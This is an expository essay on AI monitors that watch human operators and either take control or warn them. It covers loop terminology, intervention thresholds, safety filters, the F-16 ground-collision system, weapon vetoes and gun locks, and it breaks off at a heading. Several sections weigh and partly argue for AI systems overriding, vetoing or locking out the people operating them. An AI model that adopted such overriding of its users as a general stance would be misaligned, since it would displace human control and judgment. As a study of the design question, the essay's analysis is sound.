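# AI systems that monitor human operators: stepping in and steering behaviour

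## What it means for an AI to watch the person at the controls

An AI monitor is an AI system that observes a person operating a machine or process and can act on what it observes without being asked. The person is the operator, whose actions by default control the machine. Most writing on AI oversight deals with the reverse arrangement, in which a person watches an AI and stops it when it goes wrong. People disagree about how much an AI monitor should be allowed to do.

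Suppose a lorry driver on a motorway at night begins to drift out of lane. One camera shows the AI where the lorry is between the lines, and another shows it the driver's face. The AI can steer the lorry back, sound a warning and leave the steering to the driver, or lower a safety score that the driver's employer sees. The driver may have fallen asleep, but may also be moving over on purpose to leave room for a stranded car that the cameras have missed. If the driver is moving over on purpose and the AI steers back, it makes a false intervention, which means it steps in when the operator's course was safe.

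Engineers are already working on systems that take over from a sleeping driver. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes the Toyota Research Institute's Guardian, which uses a dashboard camera to detect the condition of the driver's eyes and then guides the vehicle to a halt.

### The control loop and its supervisor

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide a control loop into the functions of sensing the surroundings, deciding what to do next, and intervening. The system repeats these functions until it reaches its goal. For example, a driver keeping a lorry in lane sees the line come closer, judges the gap, turns the wheel a little and then sees what the turn has done. The word "loop" probably comes from the open and closed loops of control theory, according to Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated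 driving*. A closed loop feeds the result of each action back into the next decision, and an open loop does not.

Driving contains several such loops, one inside another. In the innermost, as Merat and colleagues describe it, the driver steers, brakes and accelerates over milliseconds to seconds. The loop around it covers manoeuvres, such as lane changes and junctions, which take seconds to minutes, and the loop around that covers the choice of route, which takes minutes to hours. The loops depend on each other, which matters for a monitor because an AI may have excellent data on the innermost loop and none on the others. For example, it can measure to the centimetre how far the lorry has moved towards the hard shoulder but have no information that the driver has decided to stop there.

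The monitor runs its own loop around the driver's. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, places an outer loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening around the inner loop that does the task. The same diagram works with an AI on the outside and a person on the inside. The AI estimates the risk of the driver's present course and steps in when the estimate passes a set level, the intervention threshold. Every stage can fail. Chin and colleagues list distorted or late sensing, rigid decisions and badly timed actions. In the lorry, these would be a dirty lens, a threshold that suits motorways but misfires at roadworks, and a tug on the wheel after the driver has already corrected.

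A camera pointed at an operator is part of a monitoring system only if a machine acts on what it records. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car supervised by a human test driver struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts* reports from the official investigation that the test driver glanced at her phone 23 times in the last three minutes and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. Investigators know this because a camera faced her, but a recording like that only provides evidence.

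In the classic theory of people and automatic machines, the person supervises from outside the control loop. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, called this supervisory control. In his strict definition, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself controls the process through feedback. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, deep-sea robots and the monitoring of hospital patients. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience.

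An AI monitor takes over the middle tasks on that list. It monitors, diagnoses and intervenes, while the lorry driver does the continuous work that Sheridan gave to the computer. Planning is harder to hand over to the AI. A workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, concluded that a supervisory system can never be completely closed, because the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Somebody likewise has to tell the lorry's AI what counts as drifting and how many points to deduct for it, and that person is more likely to work for the manufacturer or the haulage firm than to be the driver.

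### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers usually describe a person's role as in, on or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the common definitions for control systems. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without the human's approval, which suits slow, discrete decisions such as planning a trajectory. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while the human receives status updates and gives guidance. With the human out of the loop, the system observes and acts by itself, perhaps after some initial instructions.

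Merat and colleagues classify drivers differently, by attention as well as control. A driver who has physical control and monitors the road is in the loop. A driver who has handed over physical control but still monitors is on the loop. Drivers who do not monitor are out of the loop, even if they have physical control, as the drowsy lorry driver does. On this definition, a person can drop out of the loop when there is no automation to take over, and a monitor would fill that gap. Merat and colleagues add that the three categories are levels of engagement along a continuum, so an AI that uses a threshold has to draw a line between a tired driver and one who has stopped monitoring, although no sharp line exists.

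### Constitutive and corrective

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, because the prepositions alone do little to specify who causes what. A human is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that human's contribution. They call this contribution constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its outputs by default, meaning when nobody outside the process interferes, but the human could intervene from outside to prevent, change or override an output or the process itself. They call this contribution corrective and compare it to a switch.

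They illustrate the difference with an older scale that ranks automation by degree. At level five, a computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The levels are one step apart on the scale, but the causal difference is one of kind, because only at level six does the computer act when the human doesn't respond.

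Baum and Laux classify only the involvement of humans. Here we extend their scheme by placing the operator in the constitutive role and the AI in the corrective one. The driver's steering decisions are then the gate and the AI is the switch, so the lorry goes where the driver steers it unless the AI intervenes.

A lorry needs its driver to make steering decisions but not to keep moving, so it carries on when the driver falls asleep. Such a machine has no neutral state to fall back on when its operator fails, whereas a form waits if the clerk who must sign it falls asleep. Much of the appeal of a monitor that can take the wheel comes from this difference, and the appeal weakens wherever the process can safely wait.

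Baum and Laux also list five possible targets of outside correction: the output before it takes effect, the AI system, the tools of a human inside the process, that human, and the organisation around them. Reversing the roles gives the two forms of action available to an AI monitor.

- **On-the-loop intervention**: the AI acts on the operated system. It blocks, changes or replaces the operator's command, as when it steers the lorry back into lane.
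- **Over-the-loop influence**: the AI acts on the operator, whose own action still decides the outcome. The warning does this directly. The safety score does it through the employer, and so through the organisation around the driver as well.

Intervention and influence can be defined precisely. Let $x$ be the state of the lorry and the road, and let $s$ be the signal the AI sends the driver, with $s = 0$ for silence. The driver's command is $u = h(x, s)$. The lorry then carries out $v = m(x, u)$, where $m$ returns $u$ unchanged unless the AI acts on the controls. Intervention means $v \neq u$, and influence means $s \neq 0$ with $v = u$. Because $s$ affects the wheels only through $h$, a driver who ignores the warning keeps drifting. One of several designs for $m$ is the safety filter, an algorithm that passes $u$ through unless it would take the lorry out of a set of safe states.

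An override occurs when one party's command takes effect in place of the other's. Either the AI or the driver can override the other. For example, the AI can steer back against the driver's hands, and the driver can then force the wheel over again.

The responses also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call a correction synchronous if it can change a decision before the decision takes effect, and asynchronous if it comes afterwards and affects only later decisions. Steering a drifting lorry back and warning its driver are synchronous. A score that the employer reads next week is asynchronous, because it comes too late to correct the drift.

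Reversing the roles also changes the effect of a monitor that doesn't intervene. According to Baum and Laux, a human who watches an AI and has no need to intervene makes no causal difference to that particular output, though the watching still matters because the human would have corrected a bad one. A lorry driver who knows an AI is watching through a camera may drive differently even on a night when it never sounds an alert, so watching a person can influence them before any signal goes out.

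### An unsettled vocabulary

Elsewhere, "over the loop" more often describes a human. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a discussion card for project teams in the British Ministry of Defence, uses it for an operator who has strategic oversight but lacks detailed control, and who may have less information or less power to intervene than a person on the loop. *Classifying human-AI agent interaction*, from the software company Red Hat, gives the human in its "human-over-the-loop" pattern an explicit veto. It lists ten such patterns, and neither "AI on the loop" nor "AI over the loop" is among them. No earlier source found so far uses either phrase for an AI that corrects a human operator, so the two terms are best read as convenient labels.

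The term "AI-in-the-loop" has at least two meanings, which nearly contradict each other. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses it for systems in which the human decides and the AI supports. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2023) uses it for systems in which the AI replaces the user in the main loop and does most of the work.

The usage of Natarajan and colleagues is closer to the present subject. They describe a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, and she either explains that the acute pain comes first or changes the prescription. This is over-the-loop influence, though they do not call it that. But their category is wider and also includes driving in a dense city with AI assistance for collision avoidance, lane changes and adaptive cruise control, where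 the collision-avoidance system may well brake by itself. Because the category is defined by who is in charge overall, it covers both the physician's adviser and the automatic brake, even though the first acts on the person and the second on the system.

Some critics would drop the loop metaphor altogether. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that it conflates a control loop, in which instructions flow back to the machinery, with an information loop, in which somebody is only kept informed, as when a friend keeps you "in the loop". In most systems that help to make decisions about people, they say, instructions have no path back to the machinery, and the phrase "human in the loop" serves to reassure. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) makes a related complaint that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move humans further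 from the systems they are supposed to control.

The objection is strong against loose talk about offices and courts. It is weaker against the lorry, where the return path is made of steel and hydraulics. It does apply to the safety score, which can affect the driving only through a manager, a conversation and the driver's worry about keeping the job. Whether it does so is an empirical question.

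The Ministry of Defence card has the most useful warning, which is to specify which loop one means. Its example is an air-to-air missile that guides itself to the target after a pilot launches it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

### Borderline cases

An AI that gives advice only on request does not count as a monitor. A driver who asks for a quieter route is using a tool. The physician's AI counts as a monitor because she did not ask. A lane warning that the driver switched on at the start of the shift also counts, because the system then determines when to warn.

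A system that turns the steering wheel gently towards the centre of the lane, with a torque that the driver can resist, is harder to classify because the torque pushes the wheels and the driver's hands at once. Researchers call this shared control. *Shared Control Framework and Application for European Research Projects* adopts a definition in which driver and automation act together, in one cycle of perception and action, on a task that either could perform alone under ideal conditions. Merat and colleagues treat a similar case, automated steering with continuous force feedback to the driver, as one that keeps the driver in the loop "to some degree". A workable test is whether the lorry's path changes when the driver's own effort stays fixed. The torque is an intervention if it alone brings the lorry back, though a weak one that the driver can override, and it is influence if the wheel only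 trembles while the lorry keeps drifting.

When a system warns a driver and then brakes, it first influences the driver and then intervenes. The two stages are not quite independent, because a driver who knows that braking comes next may hear the warning as a threat or learn to wait for the brakes.

Another case is a lorry that will not start until an AI has confirmed that the driver is awake. The lorry needs both the driver's command and the AI's approval to start, so both parties are constitutive in Baum and Laux's terms. It still counts as on-the-loop intervention whenever the AI blocks the driver's command. The same applies to a safety score if a low enough score locks the ignition.

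Emergency braking raises the separate question of who oversees the monitor. Baum and Laux point out that a human has no time to correct a vehicle that brakes by itself in an emergency, but can set the system's sensitivity beforehand. Human oversight here means people's ability to understand, correct and stop the monitor. On the road, it may be limited to a setting that the driver never sees. Where correction in the moment is possible, it usually falls to the driver, who is then both overseeing the monitor and being monitored. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same dual role among users of chatbots and AI agents, whose makers ask them to check the outputs and approve the actions of the systems they are using.

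### Four positions and three disputes

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how much an AI monitor should do. Some would let it step in, because a sleeping driver cannot respond to a warning. Others would have it influence the driver instead, through warnings, scores or nudges (changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open), because the driver may have seen the stranded car. A third group would accept either approach as long as the operator makes the final decision. The legal duties of human oversight give this view some support. A fourth group opposes watching and steering people at all, however good the machine's record is.

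Three disputes bear on the choice. The first is whether intervention prevents more harm than it causes, counting false interventions. The second is whether influence works, and how months of warnings and scores affect the operator's skill and personal autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own reasons. The third is whether the monitor serves the aims of the driver, the employer or the manufacturer, and whether anyone can still correct it when it is wrong.

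## The case for letting the machine step in

People who want an AI monitor to take control in an emergency argue that human operators can become unable to act. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account of a system that stops F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, describes how a trained pilot can stop flying the aircraft without meaning to. Hard manoeuvres can make the pilot lose consciousness or lose track of which way is up. In combat, the pilot may have too many tasks to handle, or may focus on a target and not notice the ground getting closer. Lorry drivers can doze off or panic in less demanding conditions. Even an operator who is awake may be too overloaded to take in a warning.

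Another reason is that some harms happen too fast for even a healthy, attentive person to prevent. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 30 metres in the second and a half its driver takes to react, and a fighter pilot in a dive has less room than that.

Supporters also answer the worry about freedom by pointing out that a monitor can wait until the last moment to act. Such a monitor leaves all the operator's earlier choices alone and removes only the option of crashing, which hardly any operator wants. A pilot who is staring at a target still wants to live, so a machine that pulls the aircraft up serves that aim. The argument is much weaker where the operator wants what the machine prevents, as in some of the proposals for weapons.

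### From sensing to handing back

An intervention takes five steps. Suppose a car is approaching the back of a traffic queue. The monitor first estimates the state, meaning the car's position, speed and the gap ahead. It then predicts where the driver's present command leads, for example by assuming the driver's foot stays where it is for the next few seconds. Next it compares the prediction with a safe set, which contains the states from which some available command still avoids the crash. This test is stricter than checking whether the car has already crashed. A car ten metres from the queue at 20 metres per second is outside the safe set because ordinary brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

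If the driver's command would take the car out of the set, the monitor changes the command. Finally, it hands control back once the car is well inside the set again and someone is fit to drive. If the driver is asleep, Toyota's Guardian stops the car instead of handing control back.

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Kerianne Hobbs and Bernard Li divide it into a black box and a white box. The black box produces commands. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers can see only its inputs and outputs. The white box is a monitor whose workings the engineers know completely, and it modifies the command when a safety limit requires it. The monitor has to track the aircraft's position and predict the command's physical effects, but it doesn't need a model of the pilot's mind.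 This separation is the reason for much of the appeal of intervention, because engineers can check a small program with one job far more thoroughly than they can check a person.

### How much risk is enough

Predictions are rarely certain, so designers have to choose an intervention threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that the operator's course ends in harm if nobody interferes, $L$ the loss in that case, and $C$ the cost of a false intervention, such as a jolt, a missed turn or a shunt from the car behind. Assume for now that stepping in always prevents the harm and costs nothing when the danger is real. A monitor that holds back then has an expected cost of $pL$. A monitor that steps in pays $C$ only if the operator's course was safe, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C$. Stepping in is cheaper when

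$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If $L = 1000$ and $C = 10$, measured in the same unit, the threshold is $10/1010$, or just under one per cent. Of 101 interventions made right at the threshold, on average one prevents a loss of 1000 and the other 100 are needless and do 10 units of harm each, so gains and losses balance. Anyone who accepts these two values must also accept that the machine will step in needlessly in about 99 per cent of borderline cases.

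Hobbs and Li note that frequent false alarms and needless activations can lead people to switch a system off. In one study of trust in ground-collision avoidance, a pilot expected a single mistake to have that effect. The cost $C$ of a needless intervention must then include the protection lost on every later flight. If this raises $C$ to 200, the threshold for stepping in rises to $200/1200$, or about 17 per cent.

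Interventions can also fail. If stepping in prevents the harm only with probability $q$, the condition becomes $p > C/(C+qL)$, and with $q = 0.5$ the threshold in the first example doubles to about two per cent. Many designs wait before acting because, as the car gets closer to the queue, the monitor collects more evidence about whether the driver will brake, and its estimate of $p$ improves. Waiting does little harm until the brakes can no longer stop the car in time, when $q$ falls steeply. The best time to act is therefore just before that point, with some margin for error.

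All of this assumes the monitor's estimate of $p$ is roughly right. A monitor that reads a broken sensor can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

### The safety filter

Once the estimated risk passes the threshold, the monitor needs a command to send. A safety filter chooses the command closest to the operator's among those that keep the state safe. Engineers often write this with a barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge:

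$$v = \arg\min_{v'} \|v' - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot b(x, v') \geq -\gamma\, b(x).$$

As before, $x$ is the state, $u$ the operator's command and $v$ the command the vehicle carries out. $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes under a candidate command $v'$, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The constraint, known as the control-barrier condition, limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set. Far from the edge, $b$ is large, nearly every command satisfies the condition, and the operator's command goes through unchanged. At the edge, $b$ is zero and may not fall further. As long as some available command always satisfies the condition, a vehicle that starts inside the set stays inside it.

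A car travelling at speed $w$, with brakes that can slow it by at most $a$, needs a distance of $w^2/(2a)$ to stop. If a stationary obstacle is a distance $d$ ahead, the car has $b = d - w^2/(2a)$ to spare. At 20 m/s, with maximum braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is $400/16 = 25$ metres. The simplest filter leaves the driver alone until the obstacle is 25 metres away and then brakes as hard as it can.

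The control-barrier condition allows a gentler start. If $v$ is the rate of braking, the distance to spare changes at the rate $w(v/a - 1)$, and the condition becomes

$$v \geq a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma b}{w}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter first requires braking at 45 metres. If the obstacle comes into view only at 35 metres, there are 10 metres to spare and the filter requires at least 4 m/s². A driver who is already braking at 5 m/s² feels no difference, while for a driver who is braking at 3 m/s² the filter adds 1 m/s². With larger values of $\gamma$, the filter starts braking later, and in the limit it becomes the simple filter that waits until 25 metres.

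The same numbers show why supporters prefer a late brake to an early warning. A warning has to allow for the driver's reaction time. If that is a second and a half, the warning must sound at 55 metres, even though most attentive drivers would have braked without it. Automatic emergency braking can wait, so it doesn't have to act in most of those cases.

The filter's guarantee, however, depends on the accuracy of its model of the vehicle. Suppose rain has cut the available braking to 4 m/s² and the filter still assumes 8. The car needs 50 metres to stop, but the filter starts braking 25 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 14 m/s. The intervention still helps, since the car would have hit at 20 m/s without it, but a driver who had seen the wet road might have slowed down long before.

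### Blending two commands

Another design mixes the human's command with the machine's all the time. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, two roboticists, set out a general form of this in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). If $r$ is the command that the machine would choose by itself, the vehicle or robot carries out

$$v = (1-\alpha)u + \alpha r,$$

where the weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The machine first guesses what the person is trying to do, and the weight can rise with its confidence in the guess. This suits a person who is steering a robot arm with a joystick, because the person knows which cup to pick up but has trouble moving seven joints at once.

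Averaging the driver's steering command with the machine's can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. If the driver swerves left around a fallen branch while the machine would go right, and the two commands have equal weight, the car drives straight into the branch. A safety filter would have let the driver's swerve through. Blending also requires a guess about the person's goal, whereas a filter needs only the safe set. And a blended system intervenes whenever the machine's command has any weight and differs from the driver's, even when the driver is doing nothing dangerous.

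In "parallel autonomy", a person drives while the machine computes alongside, and the machine intervenes only if the person's driving is about to cause a crash. Toyota's Guardian follows this pattern. The term covers any algorithm that divides the work this way. One option is a safety filter. A cruder one is to replace the operator's command completely with a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have tested in advance, as the F-16 does.

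### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, has the best record for on-the-loop intervention. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident. According to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012), 34 US Air Force F-16s crashed this way between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

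Auto GCAS runs in the background and needs no input from the pilot. It combines precise navigation, a model of how the aircraft performs, and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li point out that it uses no machine learning or neural network. It has the role of an AI monitor, but its makers wrote its logic by hand, so its success is weak evidence of how a learned system would do in the same role.

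The designers put three requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, and, last, prevent collisions, even though that is the system's purpose. This ranking is more cautious than the expected-cost rule, which would accept any number of small interferences to prevent one crash if doing so lowered the total expected cost. The ranking makes sense once we account for the risk that nuisance interventions will lead pilots to switch the system off.

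The rule "do not interfere" also determines when the system steps in. Hobbs and Li explain that it manoeuvres only after the point when a human pilot would have done so. A pilot who dives low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. If the aircraft is still descending, the pilot is most likely unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. The delay therefore lets the system infer the pilot's state from the flight path, without a camera in the cockpit.

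The aircraft also recovers with the same simple manoeuvre every time, so pilots understand what it is doing. Hardware and software checks guard against a false request to pull up. Hobbs and Li also recommend making a monitor's risk settings adjustable, because what counts as a nuisance differs between missions.

Lockheed Martin says that pilots can override the system but need take no action for the protection to work. The system therefore protects an unconscious pilot by default, and a conscious pilot who disagrees with it can cancel the recovery. Pilots can also help with the recovery. When a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out in a high-speed turn, the system began to roll the aircraft upright, and the student came round and pulled harder. The student, who was from an allied country, later visited the squadron that had tested the system, as Thuloweit describes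 in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.

In tests that ended in autumn 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's combat arm. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Within weeks it made its first save, pulling a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact, according to Air Force Magazine.

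The official count of pilots and aircraft saved has grown slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory put it at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a save in July 2020, and its later, undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* put it at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Hobbs and Li gave 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 2023. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated that figure as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count has not changed in about three years, perhaps because no pilot has needed rescuing since or because nobody has updated it.

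These saves are better evidence than such tallies usually are, because the system waits until a competent pilot would already have acted. The objection that a rescued driver might have braked a moment later therefore has little force here, and none in the case of the unconscious student. The tally does not include how often the system pulled up when the pilot was already in control. The 1,670 test pull-ups show that the manoeuvre works, but not how often it happens needlessly in service. The laboratory's estimate that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these F-16 crashes is also about capability, and a dozen saves cannot confirm it.

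The Navy's purchases also support letting the machine step in. Its F/A-18 Super Hornets already carry a system that warns the pilot about terrain, but its 2026 budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), asked for one that steers the aircraft away automatically. The Navy argued that such a system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over the past two decades, in which a warning had not been enough. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a test over the California desert in which the aircraft pulled itself up from a simulated collision course. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, installation on the Super Hornet and its electronic-warfare version is about to begin.

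Fitting Auto GCAS to old aircraft is slow. Chin (2026), in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, reports the loss of a Taiwanese F-16V on a night flight over the sea after the pilot behaved as if disoriented. Auto GCAS was missing from 139 of Taiwan's F-16s, partly because engineers have to make digital software work in an aircraft originally built with analogue systems. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have saved this pilot, since he had also reported a software fault and tried to eject.

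### Weapons that refuse to fire

Some researchers would extend the idea from aircraft to weapons. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In some, commanders had judged that the military gain justified the harm, but the vast majority came from human error. Decision-makers missed signs that civilians were there, or mistook civilians for fighters. In 2015, for example, American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan after mistaking it for a military target, although the hospital had reported its location and was on the no-strike list.

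They contrast two kinds of machine. A maximally just one, MaxAI, would work out everything that ethics permits or requires, including when to kill, which they consider a remote prospect. A minimally just one, MinAI, would deal only with what is forbidden. It would recognise protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender, and block attacks on such targets, but it could never start an attack. In their trials, image-recognition software picked out red crosses on hospital tents and trucks, a person with a white flag, and people with their hands up and a rifle lying apart from them.

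The paper's appendix goes through every combination of what is true, what the operator sees and what the machine sees:

| The target is | The operator sees it as | The machine sees it as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | Correct protection |
| Protected | Protected | Not protected | Correct protection: the human holds fire |
| Protected | Not protected | Protected | Correct protection: the machine blocks fire |
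| Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Protection fails |
| Not protected | Protected | Protected | False protection |
| Not protected | Protected | Not protected | False protection: the human holds fire |
| Not protected | Not protected | Protected | False protection: the machine blocks fire |
| Not protected | Not protected | Not protected | A lawful attack goes ahead |

The weapon fires only if both the operator and the machine classify the target as unprotected. If the operator misses one protected site in ten, the machine misses two in ten, and their errors are independent, both will miss only two sites in a hundred. The drawback, shown in the lower half of the table, is that the weapon holds fire on more lawful targets. If the operator mistakes 5 per cent of lawful targets for protected ones and the machine mistakes 10 per cent, the weapon holds fire on 14.5 per cent of them.

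The operator's and the machine's errors are probably not fully independent, because dust, darkness and cloud hide a red cross from people and cameras alike. Devitt and colleagues also note that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. The machine would help most where it has information the operator lacks, such as an up-to-date map of hospitals, and their proposal includes a shared network for sending such information.

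They call MinAI a safety net that does no worse than a human alone, except when it wrongly calls off an attack, which they expect to be infrequent. But they also note that the strike on the hospital in Afghanistan was meant to defend troops on the ground. In such a situation a false intervention can lead to deaths, so the argument that a last-moment intervention does the operator almost no harm no longer applies. If $C$ is as large as $L$, the threshold $C/(C+L)$ is one half, fifty times the threshold for the car.

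An enemy can also exploit the veto, a problem that the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system does not face. If a red cross stops the other side's weapons from firing, some forces will paint one on their ammunition trucks. Devitt and colleagues would address this with new legal restrictions related to perfidy, the war crime of feigning protected status to attack. Those restrictions might deter some armies, but probably not those that already bomb hospitals on purpose.

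### A gun that locks against its owner

The most ambitious proposal applies to civilians. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) argues that guns should carry an AI that reasons about ethics and locks the weapon when firing it would be wrong. In the paper's alternative history of the mass shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, the AI notifies the police before the gunman arrives and locks his rifle when he raises it in the car park. If he continues the attack with a knife, the police can shoot him, because the AI in their guns determines that this is permissible.

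The permission comes from the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that philosophers use to justify self-defence. In the version of Bringsjord and colleagues, an action with bad effects passes if it meets several conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its net benefit exceeds a set amount.
- The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.
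- The agent would rather not have been in the situation at all.

They tested the idea in two simulations with an automated theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formal premises. In one, a gunman is about to kill innocent people, and the program took less than a second on an ordinary laptop to prove that the gun must lock. In the other, shooting the gunman would save four police officers, and it took three seconds to prove that the gun must not lock. They left for future work the last condition of the doctrine, which involves reasoning about what the agent would have preferred.

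Three seconds is a long time in a gunfight if the weapon stays locked until the proof is complete, but faster computers could solve that. Supplying the premises is harder. The program needs to be told who the gunman is, what he wants and what he is about to do, and from there it reaches the conclusion quickly. Bringsjord and colleagues openly list the ability to know any person's intentions at any time as a requirement for the AI, but the simulations do not show how it would find them out.

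Earlier work on weapons has the same gap. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveys programs that reason explicitly about ethics, beginning with the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for autonomous weapons. The governor collects evidence about a proposed attack, checks it against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war, and vetoes the attack if it breaks any. Arkin's team said they assumed targets would be identified accurately, and their test cases supplied the information in advance. Dennis and Fisher find that other systems also use simple methods for gathering evidence, or none, and that most of the effort goes into the reasoning that follows.

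*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a more abstract objection. It uses results from the theory of computation to construct a dilemma in which one choice is morally better, but no algorithm can identify that choice in every instance. In one example, drones must decide whether the program steering a convoy is malicious. The proof rules out a perfect monitor but gives no error rate, and a monitor that is wrong once in a million decisions might still be worth having. The result therefore matters less than the ordinary difficulty of telling whether a man with a gun is an attacker or just frightened.

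That difficulty separates the weapon proposals from Auto GCAS. The F-16's system has to establish where the ground is and where the aircraft is going, and engineers can measure both. It also prevents a collision that no sane pilot wants. MinAI likewise serves the operator's own aims when the operator means to obey the law, but it has to judge legal status, which a camera can show only partly. A camera can show a red cross, but it may not show that a hospital has lost its protection because fighters are attacking from inside it. The gun lock has to infer the owner's intentions and then act against them, and a mistake could disarm somebody defending their life.

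Bringsjord and colleagues also propose, almost in passing, something much closer to Auto GCAS. A car could be designed not to move when the would-be driver is drunk, for example with a blood alcohol level above 0.08 per cent. They note that drunk drivers were involved in more than 10,000 American deaths in 2017. Blood alcohol is a physical quantity, and the car doesn't have to infer where the driver is going or why. The lock can still be wrong for somebody who is fleeing a fire, but such cases are rare, and a driver who is wrongly stopped usually only has to pay for a taxi.

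*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian product based on the idea behind MinAI but without the veto. The system looks for surrendering or injured people, non-combatants and protected symbols. When it finds someone or something that the law protects, it alerts the operator and shows a confidence level. The operator still decides whether to fire, and people keep the legal responsibility. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework for the system, which the team reviews every six months.

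## The case for acting on the person instead of the system

The designers of Athena AI included an alert but no veto. People who favour influence over intervention would make the same choice for most machines, because the operator, like the driver making room for the stranded car, often has information that the machine lacks. If the AI steers the lorry back, it relies only on its cameras, whereas a warning lets the driver weigh it against the view through the windscreen.

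A wrong warning also usually does less harm than a wrong takeover. Let $p$ again be the probability of harm and $L$ the loss. Suppose every warning, needed or not, causes a small loss $k$ and prevents the harm with probability $r$. A warning is then worth giving when $prL > k$, or $p > k/(rL)$. With $L = 1000$, $k = 1$ and $r = 0.8$, the monitor should warn once the risk passes 0.125 per cent. That is roughly an eighth of the threshold for the takeover in the earlier example, which was about one per cent with a loss of 10 from a false intervention. But a loud alarm can startle a driver into braking for nothing, and a driver who trusts the monitor may obey a wrong warning.

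Supporters also hope that operators will learn. A driver who corrects the vehicle's drift gets practice at it, and one who hears the same alert at three every morning may start taking a break before then.

The case for influencing operators applies only to those who can still respond. Influence does not help a driver who is fast asleep, because $r$ is close to zero.

### No neutral layout

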